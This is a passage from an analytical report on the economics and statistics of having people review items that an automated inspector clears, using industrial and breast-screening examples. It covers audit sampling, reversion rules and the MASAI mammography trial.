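If a machine misses 10% of defects and a person misses 20%, the share that escapes both will be 2% (10% × 20%) only if the defects the machine misses are no harder for the person to catch than any others.

In the mammography records that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, the model missed 25.8% of the 864 women with cancer at the 0.20 threshold, and the radiologists missed 17.1%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 38 of the same women, but both missed 82. The radiologists missed 10% of the cancers that the model flagged and 37% of those it cleared. Some of the 82 cancers may have been invisible to anyone at the time, which is an extreme case of a cancer being hard for both to detect.

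A little algebra shows what the multiplication leaves out. Let x be the chance that the machine misses a particular defect, and y the chance that a person does. If chance alone decides each outcome once the difficulty of the defect is fixed, the share that both miss is the average of x·y over all defects:

share missed by both = (average x) × (average y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive when the same defects are hard for both. It would be negative if defects that were hard for one were easy for the other, and the pair would then miss fewer defects than the product of their miss rates implies.

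Suppose that 50 of the 60 defects in the running example are easy and 10 are hard:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Machine's miss rate | 2% | 50% | 10% |
| Person's miss rate | 12% | 60% | 20% |
| Average number missed by both | 0.12 | 3 | 3.12 |

The person finds 80% of all defects when working alone, but only 48% of the six that the machine misses. An average of 3.12 defects therefore escape both, whereas multiplying the overall rates predicts 1.2. Inattention and misplaced trust do not cause this gap, so training reviewers to concentrate would not fix it.

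Experiments on visual search differ on how much misses depend on the target and how much on chance. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. For one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an earlier study of a simple letter search in which misses were largely random. A second look catches more of the missed targets when misses are random. Faint cracks and small tumours vary in difficulty far more than printed letters do, so a second look for them will probably miss many of the same ones.

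Showing people the machine's answer can make them more likely to repeat its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

### Recalculating the break-even

The next table applies these catch rates to the running example and keeps every other input the same. The machine has 90% sensitivity, and 0.0635% of its clears are wrong.

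| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | e* | Net gain from reviewing all clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 80% | 0.0375% | $39,312 |
| Reduced in proportion to the Boston result | 64% | 0.047% | $20,112 |
| Easy and hard defects, as above | 48% | 0.0625% | $912 |
| Half the starting value | 40% | 0.075% | −$8,688 |
| Ultra-rare items in the baggage game | 27% | 0.111% | −$24,288 |

At a catch rate of 40%, e* doubles to 0.075%, and reviewing the clears loses money even with this machine, because reviewers find 2.4 misses on average instead of 4.8 for the same wages.

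A reviewer who has become reluctant to object will probably make fewer false changes too, which offsets a little of the loss. If the false-change rate also halved, to 0.5%, e* would be 0.069%, still above the machine's error rate.

The catch rate may also fall as the machine improves. Its errors become rarer, people trust it more, and the remaining misses tend to be the hard ones. In the example with easy and hard defects, suppose a new machine misses no easy defects and three hard ones. Its sensitivity is then 95%, and reviewers catch only 40% of its misses.

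So e falls while e* rises toward it. The next table assumes that the catch rate drops by 20 percentage points, an invented figure, each time the number of misses halves.

| Sensitivity | Error rate among clears | Catch rate | e* | Net gain from review | Net gain if the catch rate stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.127% | 80% | 0.0375% | $135,282 | $135,282 |
| 90% | 0.0635% | 60% | 0.050% | $15,312 | $39,312 |
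| 95% | 0.0318% | 40% | 0.075% | −$32,673 | −$8,673 |

Review stops paying for itself when the machine's sensitivity reaches 94.1% if reviewers catch a fixed share of its misses, but at about 91.5% if that share falls as misses become rarer. A service that assumed reviewers always caught four misses in five, and so kept reviewing until 94%, would pay for checks that cost more than they saved from about 91.5% onward.

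Rarity alone is unlikely to produce such a steep fall. In Wolfe's 2005 experiment, the share of targets found dropped from 84% to 70% as prevalence fell tenfold, or about four points for each halving. At that slope, review would stop paying once the machine's sensitivity reached about 93.6%, only slightly earlier than if the reviewers' catch rate stayed fixed. The greater risks are that the 80% catch rate came from an unrealistic test, or that automation bias and the difficulty of the remaining cases account for most of the decline.

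A low catch rate is a strange reason to drop review, because it also means that more errors escape while review continues. With the 90%-sensitivity machine, reviewers who catch 40% of misses let through an average of 3.6 per 10,000 items, compared with 1.2 for reviewers who catch 80%. A service should find out whether it can improve its reviewers at a reasonable price before dropping review. Selective review may also help, because reviewers would meet errors more often. In the earlier example, the higher-scoring clears contained five misses in 2,449, about three times the average rate.

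### Planting known errors

Airport security already uses planted errors. Threat image projection adds a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and screeners who spot it get immediate feedback. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for letters among similar shapes, with and without extra displays that contained a target and gave feedback. In the experiment that tracked their eyes, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted ones and 75.6% with them, with no significant change in false alarms. The planted targets seemed to work by drawing people's eyes to similar shapes, not by making them search longer.

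The main limitation of planting errors is that reviewers get better at finding only the kinds that are planted. In one experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. An inspection service can plant only the errors it knows about, so planting won't prepare reviewers for a new kind of crack.

Planting can also cost more than it saves. The experiment used one planted display for every three real ones. At that ratio, a service with 9,449 clears would need about 3,150 extra reviews, costing about $15,700 at $5 each, while a gain of 7.6 points in the catch rate would prevent only about $9,100 in losses. Becker and colleagues also raised detection with one planted display for every five real ones, in a simpler search for a single letter. At that ratio, the extra reviews would cost about $9,400, so planting would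 roughly break even if it raised the catch rate by the same amount.

Earlier results are also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, though false alarms rose too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too quick to report cancer.

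The stronger reason to plant a few errors is to measure the catch rate under normal working conditions. Suppose a service plants 100 wrong clears over a year and reviewers catch 40. The true rate is probably between about 31% and 50%, which is enough to rule out 80%. The extra reading costs only $500, though preparing the cases costs more. The researchers in Boston had to invent names, record numbers and histories, then keep the planted results out of the official records. They called the process challenging but thought it could become a routine audit.

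### Hiding the machine's answer

A reviewer who records an opinion before seeing the machine's answer can't simply copy it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that recording an opinion first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. For screening, the largest body of evidence concerns human colleagues rather than machines.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women to compare English centres where the second reader could see the first reader's decision with centres where the computer hid it. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed such a woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not the decision was visible.

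Hiding the first reader's decision reduced the copying of flags but made no visible difference to clears. Centres that hid the decision recalled fewer women overall, with no clear change in the cancer detection rate. But the centres weren't assigned at random, and first readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their decisions, so some of the difference in recalls must have other causes.

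A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite is more encouraging. Screening found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's result and 76% when they could, though blind reading also led to more biopsies in healthy women. The Dutch programme had no arbitration for disputed cases. A machine's all-clear may also sway reviewers more than a colleague's does, which would make hiding it more useful.

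The main drawback of hiding the machine's answer is that reviews take longer. In the Swedish study, two readings together took an average of 21 seconds without the software and 13 seconds with it. If hiding the answer lengthened every review in the running example by the same proportion, a review would cost about $8.08 instead of $5. Reviewing the items cleared by the 90%-sensitivity machine would then pay only if reviewers caught at least 72% of its misses. If hiding the answer raised the catch rate from 40% to 80%, review would go from losing almost $9,000 to gaining about $10,000. An improvement to 60% would not be enough, and hiding the answer would not make hard cases easier to judge.

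### Shorter sessions and second thoughts

Rules that limit continuous viewing to 20 or 30 minutes are based mainly on laboratory studies of vigilance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport test in which one group of screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time, while another worked for up to an hour and took breaks when they wanted. The two groups found the same share of planted threats.

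Breaks take up working time and can also increase false alarms. English readers recalled more women just after a break, without finding more cancers. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the gap between their highest and lowest recall rates would mean 28,400 needless recalls. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend uninterrupted sessions of whatever length the reader chooses. In the running example, a paid ten-minute break in every hour would raise the cost of a review to $6 and e* to 0.044%, even if it led to no extra false changes.

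*Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Major discrepancies affected 2% of their reports in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A second study, covering 2.9 million examinations, found more major discrepancies with longer shifts and heavier workloads. Limiting very long shifts has better support than requiring breaks every half hour.

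Letting reviewers correct their answers may be the cheapest way to reduce missed errors. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people who seldom see a target get into the habit of answering quickly, and that many of their misses are slips they would correct if they could. Software that opens the next image as soon as the reviewer presses "agree" should therefore have a button that returns to the previous one.

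## Showing that errors are rare enough, and restoring review when they are not

The calculations so far assume the machine's error rate is known. In practice, a service must estimate it from outputs that people check, and keep checking in case it changes. An *audit sample* is a random share of the outputs that would otherwise go unreviewed, which a person checks to measure the error rate. A *reversion rule*, fixed in advance, restores full human review when monitored figures go outside set limits.

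### How many clears to check

If a share e of clears are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen clears are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. An error-free sample gives 95% confidence that e is below a limit if a machine with an error rate equal to the limit would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. This requires n to be about 3 divided by the limit, or about 8,000 clears for the running example's break-even rate of 0.0375%.

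A good enough machine can easily fail this test. The machine with 95% sensitivity has an error rate of 0.0318%, so 8,000 of its clears contain 2.5 errors on average and have only an 8% chance of containing none. A fairer test checks more clears and allows some errors. The table shows how many clears it must check to give a machine an 80% chance of passing, while keeping the same 95% confidence.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 8,000 clears | Clears needed in the larger test | Errors allowed |
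|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0318% | 8% | About 660,000 | About 220 |
| 0.01875% (half of e*) | 22% | About 52,000 | 12 |
| 0.00375% (a tenth of e*) | 74% | About 12,700 | 1 |

Checking 660,000 clears at $5 each would cost $3.3 million. Dropping review of this machine's clears saves only 92 cents per clear, so the test would pay for itself after about 3.6 million more clears. It makes little sense for a service this close to break-even to pay for proof that dropping review saves money. A machine with a tenth of the break-even error rate is much easier to approve.

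### Testing on known defects

Most of those 8,000 clears give no information about misses, because they are of sound items, which have no defect to miss. The clears come from about 8,500 inspected items, of which only 51 are defective. A service with a collection of proven defects can test the machine on those instead. In the running example, review breaks even at a sensitivity of 94.1%, and finding 50 defects out of 50 gives 95% confidence that sensitivity is higher than that. The machine with 95% sensitivity again has only an 8% chance of finding all 50. The test needs far fewer readings, but the 50 defects must resemble those in live work, and the service must know the prevalence.

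Aerospace companies use a similar test to qualify inspectors. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector who finds 29 flaws out of 29 has shown at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. Someone who detects exactly 90% of flaws would pass only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). The standard in qualification tests for reactor-tube inspection is 80% detection with 90% confidence. Finding 11 flaws out of 11 is enough to meet it, because someone who detects exactly 80% would do that only 8.6% of the time (0.8¹¹).

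An inspector who misses one of the 29 flaws may be tested on 17 more and passes by finding them all. ASTM treats 45 out of 46 as showing the same 90% detection with 95% confidence. But the second chance raises the pass rate of an inspector who detects exactly 90% of flaws to 7.2%, so confidence in the whole procedure is closer to 93%. Good inspectors still often fail the first round. One who detects 95% of flaws has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who detects 99% has a 75% chance.

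The test must use separate flaws. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* warns that inspecting the same 29 cracks twice doesn't make a sample of 58, because some cracks are harder to detect than others. If the software always gives the same answer to the same image, a second run adds no information. When the result is simply "crack" or "no crack", the test also needs uncracked sites, since a machine that flagged everything would otherwise pass. The handbook recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones.

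These tests apply to flaws of one type and size. The handbook recommends using at least 60 cracks of different sizes to estimate a whole POD curve from hit-or-miss results. About 30 are enough if the equipment records the strength of each signal, which carries more information than a hit or a miss.

A long record without accidents is a poor substitute for these tests. NASA used a set of supposedly detectable flaw sizes for more than half a century without failures. When its engineers traced where the figures came from, they found that some were based on undocumented judgement. Others came from a statistical analysis that was usually too optimistic and contained a key mathematical error.

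### Six cracks in 33,630 holes

The closest real example of such a demonstration concerns dropping an inspection altogether. SpaceX suggested to NASA that some inspections of spacecraft parts added little because they rarely found flaws. *A Methodology to Evaluate the Feasibility of Descoping Nondestructive Evaluation* (Leser, Parker and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk added by dropping an inspection and applies it to SpaceX's eddy-current records for bolt holes.

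The first search of the database returned 54,807 inspections, with a rejection rate above 2%. The team removed duplicates, abandoned forms, and records of holes that nobody proposed to stop inspecting. It also removed the first two years of records, when drawings and reporting forms were changing often. In the remaining 33,630 inspections, 85 holes had failed at first. Technicians had smoothed those holes and inspected them again, which removed most of the false alarms. Five still failed, and the team counted a sixth as a failure because the smoothing had removed too much metal to tell whether the hole had been cracked.

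Six cracks in 33,630 holes is 0.018%, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.035%, which the team rounds to 0.04%. NASA's lowest risk class requires a failure probability below one in a million. Leser and colleagues cautiously assume that any detectable crack would cause a failure, so reaching that class would take at least 3 million inspections with no cracks. They don't expect such a record to be available, and conclude that dropping the inspection will normally mean accepting more risk.

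All six cracks were in one of the three kinds of part. If the kinds had equal crack rates and cracks occurred independently, this would happen only about once in 230 times. The team found it hard to say whether combining the parts was a mistake, but the pattern is a good reason to analyze them separately. The upper limit for the affected part alone is about 0.1%, nearly three times the combined figure.

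The method also requires a stable manufacturing process, and any change to that process restarts the record from zero. An update to the inspection software should restart it too. NASA's *NESC Develops Method for Estimating Risk When Reducing NDE* adds that monitoring must continue after the inspection is dropped, which is harder because that inspection was one way of monitoring the process.

### Why misses are slow to appear

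A service that checks only flagged items can measure how many flags are false, but not how many defects the machine misses. The number of true flags is only weak evidence of misses. If the running example's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the machine would find 48 defects in 10,000 items instead of 54. Chance alone often changes the count by that much, and a small fall in prevalence would too.

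Checking flags and clears at different rates causes a subtler error, which statisticians call verification bias. Suppose a service checks all 551 flags and a tenth of the clears, and its checkers make no mistakes. It finds 54 defects among the flags and an average of 0.6 among the sampled clears. Dividing 54 by 54.6 gives a sensitivity of 99%. But each sampled clear represents ten, so the correct calculation counts 6 misses instead of 0.6 and divides 54 by 60, which gives 90%.

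Bordone's *An Integrated Model for the Performance Evaluation of Manufacturing Systems* gives a formula for how the required sample grows as defects become rarer. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a service needs 139 defects. If 0.6% of items are defective, it must determine whether each of about 23,000 items is defective to find that many.

A service can avoid those checks by waiting for missed defects to come to light, but it will learn the error rate late, and its early estimates will be too low. Suppose misses come to light at a steady rate over the two years after each inspection. A service that counts the known misses among all its clears from the past two years will have found only half of the actual misses. The machine with 90% sensitivity would then appear to have an error rate of 0.0318%, below break-even, when the true rate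 is 0.0635%. If the vendor updates the software every year, each version's record will be complete only after the service has stopped using it. The final count can be wrong too, because some patients move away, and some cancers that appear later weren't visible on the original scan.

### Auditors who make mistakes

An auditor who catches 80% of wrong clears will underestimate the error rate by a fifth, so the error-free sample must grow from 8,000 clears to 10,000. If the auditor catches only 40%, it must grow to 20,000.

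False changes distort the estimate even more. If q is the share of clears the auditor objects to, then

q = d·e + a·(1 − e), so e = (q − a) / (d − a)

For the machine with 90% sensitivity, an auditor with d = 80% and a = 1% objects to 1.05% of clears, almost always wrongly. If the auditor's false-change rate is really 1.1% but the service believes it is 1%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.19%, three times the true rate. An audit of rare errors therefore needs a more accurate test, such as further imaging or cutting the part open, to settle each objection, rather than subtracting an assumed number of false ones.

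A service that reviews everything the machine clears still needs an audit. ASTM (2011) defines "checking inspection" as taking a sample of units that a crew has already inspected, to find out how well the crew is working. Such a sample measures the errors that reviewers miss, provided the second check is better than the first or independent of it.

### Using a second machine to audit the first

Several methods published in 2026 combine a few human judgements with many automated ones. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to judge another's answers, and used human labels to measure how often the judge was wrong. They corrected for the judge's errors with the same algebra as the auditor formula above. They also asked whether measuring those errors took fewer human labels than having people check a random sample of answers.

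On a set of text questions, the judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of models, even before counting the cost of running it. In the best pairing, checking answers directly would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. With computing costs included, the judge paid for itself in that pairing if a human label cost more than 9 cents, but in the least favourable of the six, a label had to cost more than $21.55. On a set of questions with images, the judge saved no labels in any pairing.

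This approach works much worse when errors are rare. Suppose a second machine objects to 80% of the running example's misses and 1% of its correct clears. By Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring the second machine's errors precisely enough would take about 25 times as many human labels as auditing the clears directly. The second machine would save labels only if it objected to fewer than about 4 in 10,000 correct clears.

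A second machine, or the first machine's own scores, can still help decide which items to check. In the earlier example, most of the misses were among the 2,449 higher-scoring clears. Drawing 57% of the audit sample from that group, then weighting each group by its true size, would give the same precision with about a third fewer checks. Choi and colleagues found that the way labels are divided among groups affects the error. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each confidence group was sampled in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels.

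*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a service wants to know whether its error rate is 0.0635% or 0.0318%, and starts with even odds. Each error it finds doubles the odds of the higher rate, and every 2,200 or so correct clears halve them. The service stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favor of either rate. If the lower rate is true, this takes about 27,000 checks on average, compared with about 50,000 for a fixed-size test with the same reliability.

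Their method also decides whether to get each piece of evidence from a machine, a person, or a machine followed by a person. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the machine, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human checks were expensive but still worth using for some items. The method used almost only people when human checks were cheap, and relied on the machine when they were very expensive. It treats human answers as correct and needs a pilot set that both have judged. The machine with 90% sensitivity would have to make about 157,000 clears to produce 100 wrong ones for that pilot, so an inspection service would probably need a collection of known misses.

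### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge published the first plan for moving between full inspection and sampling in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen at random. After one bad item, return to step 1.

If a share p of items are bad and inspectors make no mistakes, the long-run share inspected is

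F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The share of bad items that get through is p(1 − F). This share has a maximum because a high p keeps the plan in full inspection most of the time. In the running example, keeping the maximum below 0.0375% while sampling a tenth of clears requires an i of about 2,940.

| Machine's error rate | Share of clears checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0318% | 22% | 0.025% |
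| 0.0635% | 42% | 0.037% |
| 0.127% | 82% | 0.023% |

The machine in the middle row lets the most errors through because its error rate is high enough to matter but low enough that it keeps qualifying for sampling.

This guarantee depends on a stable error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without that assumption, but here it is 0.31%, about eight times higher. Hryniewicz explains that this higher limit describes an "evil demon" who knows when inspection is light and produces bad items only then. Real machines don't time their errors to avoid inspection. A more serious problem is that both limits assume perfect inspectors. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, that fifth gets through even under full review, and the plan can't guarantee a lower limit.

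### Smaller steps and whole batches

Later plans reduce inspection more gradually. In Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 plan, which Hryniewicz also describes, the sampling rate drops one level after each run of good items and rises one level after a bad item. If the rates after full inspection were 50%, 25% and 12.5%, and each reduction required 2,940 error-free checks, a service would process 20,580 clears before reaching the lowest rate. A stricter version returns to full inspection after any bad item.

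The stricter version is safer after a large rise in errors. If reviewers sample 12.5% of items and catch 80% of the errors in the sample, an average of 9 errors escape before they catch one. Going back one level at a time then lets through an average of 4 more at 25% sampling and 1.5 more at 50% before full review returns.

SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains that *skip-lot sampling* applies the same idea to batches. After enough good batches in a row, the inspector checks only some batches. This is convenient if each batch takes time to fetch or set up, but it can miss short-lived faults. Suppose a scanner fault causes 20 wrong clears in one day. Checking a tenth of every day's clears has an 81% chance of catching at least one wrong clear, while checking all the clears from one day in ten has a 10% chance.

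ISO (2026) covers normal, tightened, reduced and skip-lot inspection in the new edition of its sampling standard, ISO 2859-1. The previous edition, ISO (1999), describes the switching rules as protection for the customer if quality gets worse and an incentive to reduce inspection if it stays good. It lists maintenance operations and data records among the things the rules can apply to. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling* set out the main changes:

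| Current inspection | What happens | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches fail | Stop sampling inspection |
| Normal | Switching score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails, or production becomes irregular | Normal |

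For the strictest single-sample plans, which allow no more than one bad item, each accepted batch adds 2 to the score and a failed batch resets it to zero. Reduced inspection therefore requires 15 accepted batches in a row.

These rules need careful adaptation when errors are very rare. Suppose a service checks 200 clears from each batch of 2,000, and a batch fails if reviewers find any error. If the error rate rises tenfold, from 0.0318% to 0.318%, only 40% of batches fail. Tightened inspection, which still checks only a sample, begins after an average of more than five batches, or about 11,000 clears.

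### A sudden rise in errors

Suppose the service is checking a tenth of its clears under Dodge's plan when a software update makes the machine worse. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the clears they check, so each wrong clear has an 8% chance of being checked and caught. On average, the first catch takes 12.5 wrong clears, so 11.5 escape before it.

| New error rate | Average number of clears until the first caught error | Average escaped errors | Chance that full review ends after the next 2,940 clears |
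|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0635% | 19,700 | 11.5 | 22% |
| 0.318% | 3,940 | 11.5 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,250 | 11.5 | Practically zero |

The number of escaped errors doesn't depend on how bad the machine has become, because a worse machine produces errors faster but reviewers also catch one sooner. The number still varies a lot by chance, and in one case in twenty at least 36 errors escape. The last column shows that full review continues after a large rise in the error rate but often ends too soon after a small one.

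At an error rate of 0.318%, a service with 1,000 clears a week lets through about three more errors for each week it waits for confirmation after catching the first one. If it has kept the images, it can recover some of the earlier errors by rechecking all clears since the update. At that rate, this would take about 3,540 extra reviews on average and might find most of the 11.5 errors, though some will be hard cases that the reviewers also miss.

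Hryniewicz thinks the weakest point of Dodge's plan is that it returns to full inspection after a single bad item, because frequent switching disrupts the work. A later version returns to full inspection only if a second bad item appears soon after the first. In the example, this change would double the average number of escaped errors to 23.

If the error rate is still 0.0318%, returning to full review is a false alarm that lasts about 4,400 clears on average and costs about $3,600. If the rate has risen to 0.318%, waiting for a second error costs about $160,000 more than returning at once. It is therefore better to return after one confirmed error, unless fewer than about one alarm in 45 is real or switching is very disruptive.

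A reversion rule can also use figures that don't require human checks. The machine in the running example flags 5.5% of items, so a service could restore full review if the rate over 5,000 items falls outside 4.5% to 6.5%, which chance alone would seldom cause. If a scanner fault lowered the flag rate to 4%, this rule would usually catch it within 5,000 items. It would miss a new kind of crack that the machine confidently clears, so a service that wants protection against both should use the flag rate alongside the audit sample.

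A software update justifies a return to full review even before any error appears. Bordone simulated an inspection system on a production line for hydrogen injectors, using assumed learning curves, and found that activating the learning system after 2,240 parts instead of 840 lowered the accumulated cost of errors without reducing long-run output. The best delay depended on the relative costs of misses and false alarms. An updated machine can go through the test on known defects before live use, and full review can continue until the new version has its own track record.

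The rule should also name who can restore review, how quickly they must act, and what evidence would justify dropping it again. Otherwise, people who benefit from the savings may argue that the first error was bad luck.

### What an audit sample is worth

The machine with 95% sensitivity is already below the break-even error rate, so auditing a tenth of the items it clears out of 10,000 costs $867 more than it saves by catching errors. However, the audit gives early warning if the error rate rises.

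Suppose the error rate rises to 0.318%, and nobody would notice for 50,000 clears without an audit. The audit leads to full review after about 3,940 clears on average. Full review of the remaining 46,060 prevents about 117 escaped errors and saves about $2.1 million after paying the reviewers. At these prices, the audit is worthwhile if such a rise happens at least once in about 24 million inspected items.

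The best sampling rate depends on how often rises occur. If a large one happens about once in N clears, the average loss before the audit detects it is roughly L/f, where L is the loss from an escaped error. Let k be the net cost of checking one clear. The total cost is then lowest when

f ≈ √[L / (kN)]

For this machine, k is $0.92. The best audit rate is about 15% if N is one million and about 5% if N is ten million. If rises in the error rate become a hundred times less frequent, that justifies only a tenfold cut in the audit. As the machine's error rate approaches break-even, k approaches zero and the formula implies checking everything, which agrees with Deming's advice for close cases. The formula assumes that the audit is the only way to discover a rise, so a service with other reliable warnings can check less.

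### Keeping reviewers in reserve

A reversion rule works only if reviewers are available. Suppose a service's machine clears 200,000 items a year and each review takes three minutes. Full review takes 10,000 hours, or about seven people working 1,500 hours each. A 10% audit takes 1,000 hours, which is less than one full-time job. A service that drops full review will therefore be tempted to let the other reviewers go.

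If the error rate then rises to 0.318% and it takes six months to hire and train replacements, the machine will wrongly clear about 318 items in that time. The remaining staff will catch about 25 of them, while a full team would have caught about 254, so the shortage costs about $4.6 million. For the machine with 95% sensitivity, replacing full review with a 10% audit saves only about $165,000 a year, so one such rise every 28 years would cancel the saving. For a machine whose error rate is a tenth of the break-even rate, the saving is about $970,000 a year, and a rise every five years would cancel it.

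The service can keep more people qualified by sharing the audit among them. Seven reviewers would each check about 2,900 cleared items a year, but each would see less than one real miss on average, so they would also need planted errors for practice. Reviewing flagged items uses only some of their skills.

A smaller reserve may be enough if it can concentrate on the riskiest clears. About two reviewers could read the higher-scoring quarter, which held most of the misses in the earlier example, while the service recruited more. This approach fails if the new errors have low scores. In that case, a service without enough reviewers has to hold back the machine's clears until someone can read them, send them to an outside team, or stop inspecting. It should choose one of these options before it reduces its staff, and restore full review for a few days each year to test whether the reserve can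 do the work.

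## Breast screening, from two readers to one or none

Some of the largest trials of software taking over work from human readers have been in breast screening. Most organised programmes in Europe use *double reading*, in which two people read every mammogram independently. In Germany, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, if either radiologist sees something suspicious, both join a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in their study, about 118 had their mammograms discussed at a conference, 42 were recalled and 6 had cancer. In Britain, disagreements go to arbitration, and Warren and colleagues note that some centres also send every proposed recall to arbitration.

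As in the arrangements compared earlier, software can help the readers, replace one of the two, or be the only reader of the exams it clears. It can also sort exams by score, so that one person reads the low-scoring exams and two people read the rest.

Trials of these arrangements differ in what they test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, pools the Swedish trials MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with a Korean study, AI-STREAM, but advises against using the average. Two other large studies are PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, and AITIC, a Spanish trial that Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*.

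| Study | Role of the software | People reading each exam | Cancers found, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM | Aid to a single reader | 1 | 5.7 per 1,000 against 5.0 |
| PRAIM | Aid to one or both of two readers | 2 | 6.7 per 1,000 against 5.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One of two readers | 1 | 4% more |
| MASAI | Sorter and aid | 1 or 2 | 6.4 per 1,000 against 5.0 |
| AITIC | Sole reader of clears, aid for the rest | 0 or 2 | 15% more |

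### MASAI: one reader for most women

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, excluding 19 of the women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of exams went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, which fits the 44% cut in reading that the trial reported.

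| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so AI-supported reading passed their test, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

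The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret, because finding harmless cancers also raises measured sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 could be cancers that the next screening round would have found, or cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

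Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers *in situ*, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 centimetres or otherwise at a later tumour stage (38 against 48).

False calls occurred in about 1.5% of healthy women in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, which found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

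In MASAI, radiologists gained a software aid at the same time as most exams lost their second reader. The aid may have helped enough to hide a loss from dropping the second reader. To calculate how much a second reader adds once the software is in place, a programme would need to compare single and double reading, both with the software, and MASAI did not include that comparison.

The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of these women would get two readers under MASAI's rule. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so most of the cancers that human readers had missed would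 still go to a single reader.

### PRAIM: two readers and a safety net

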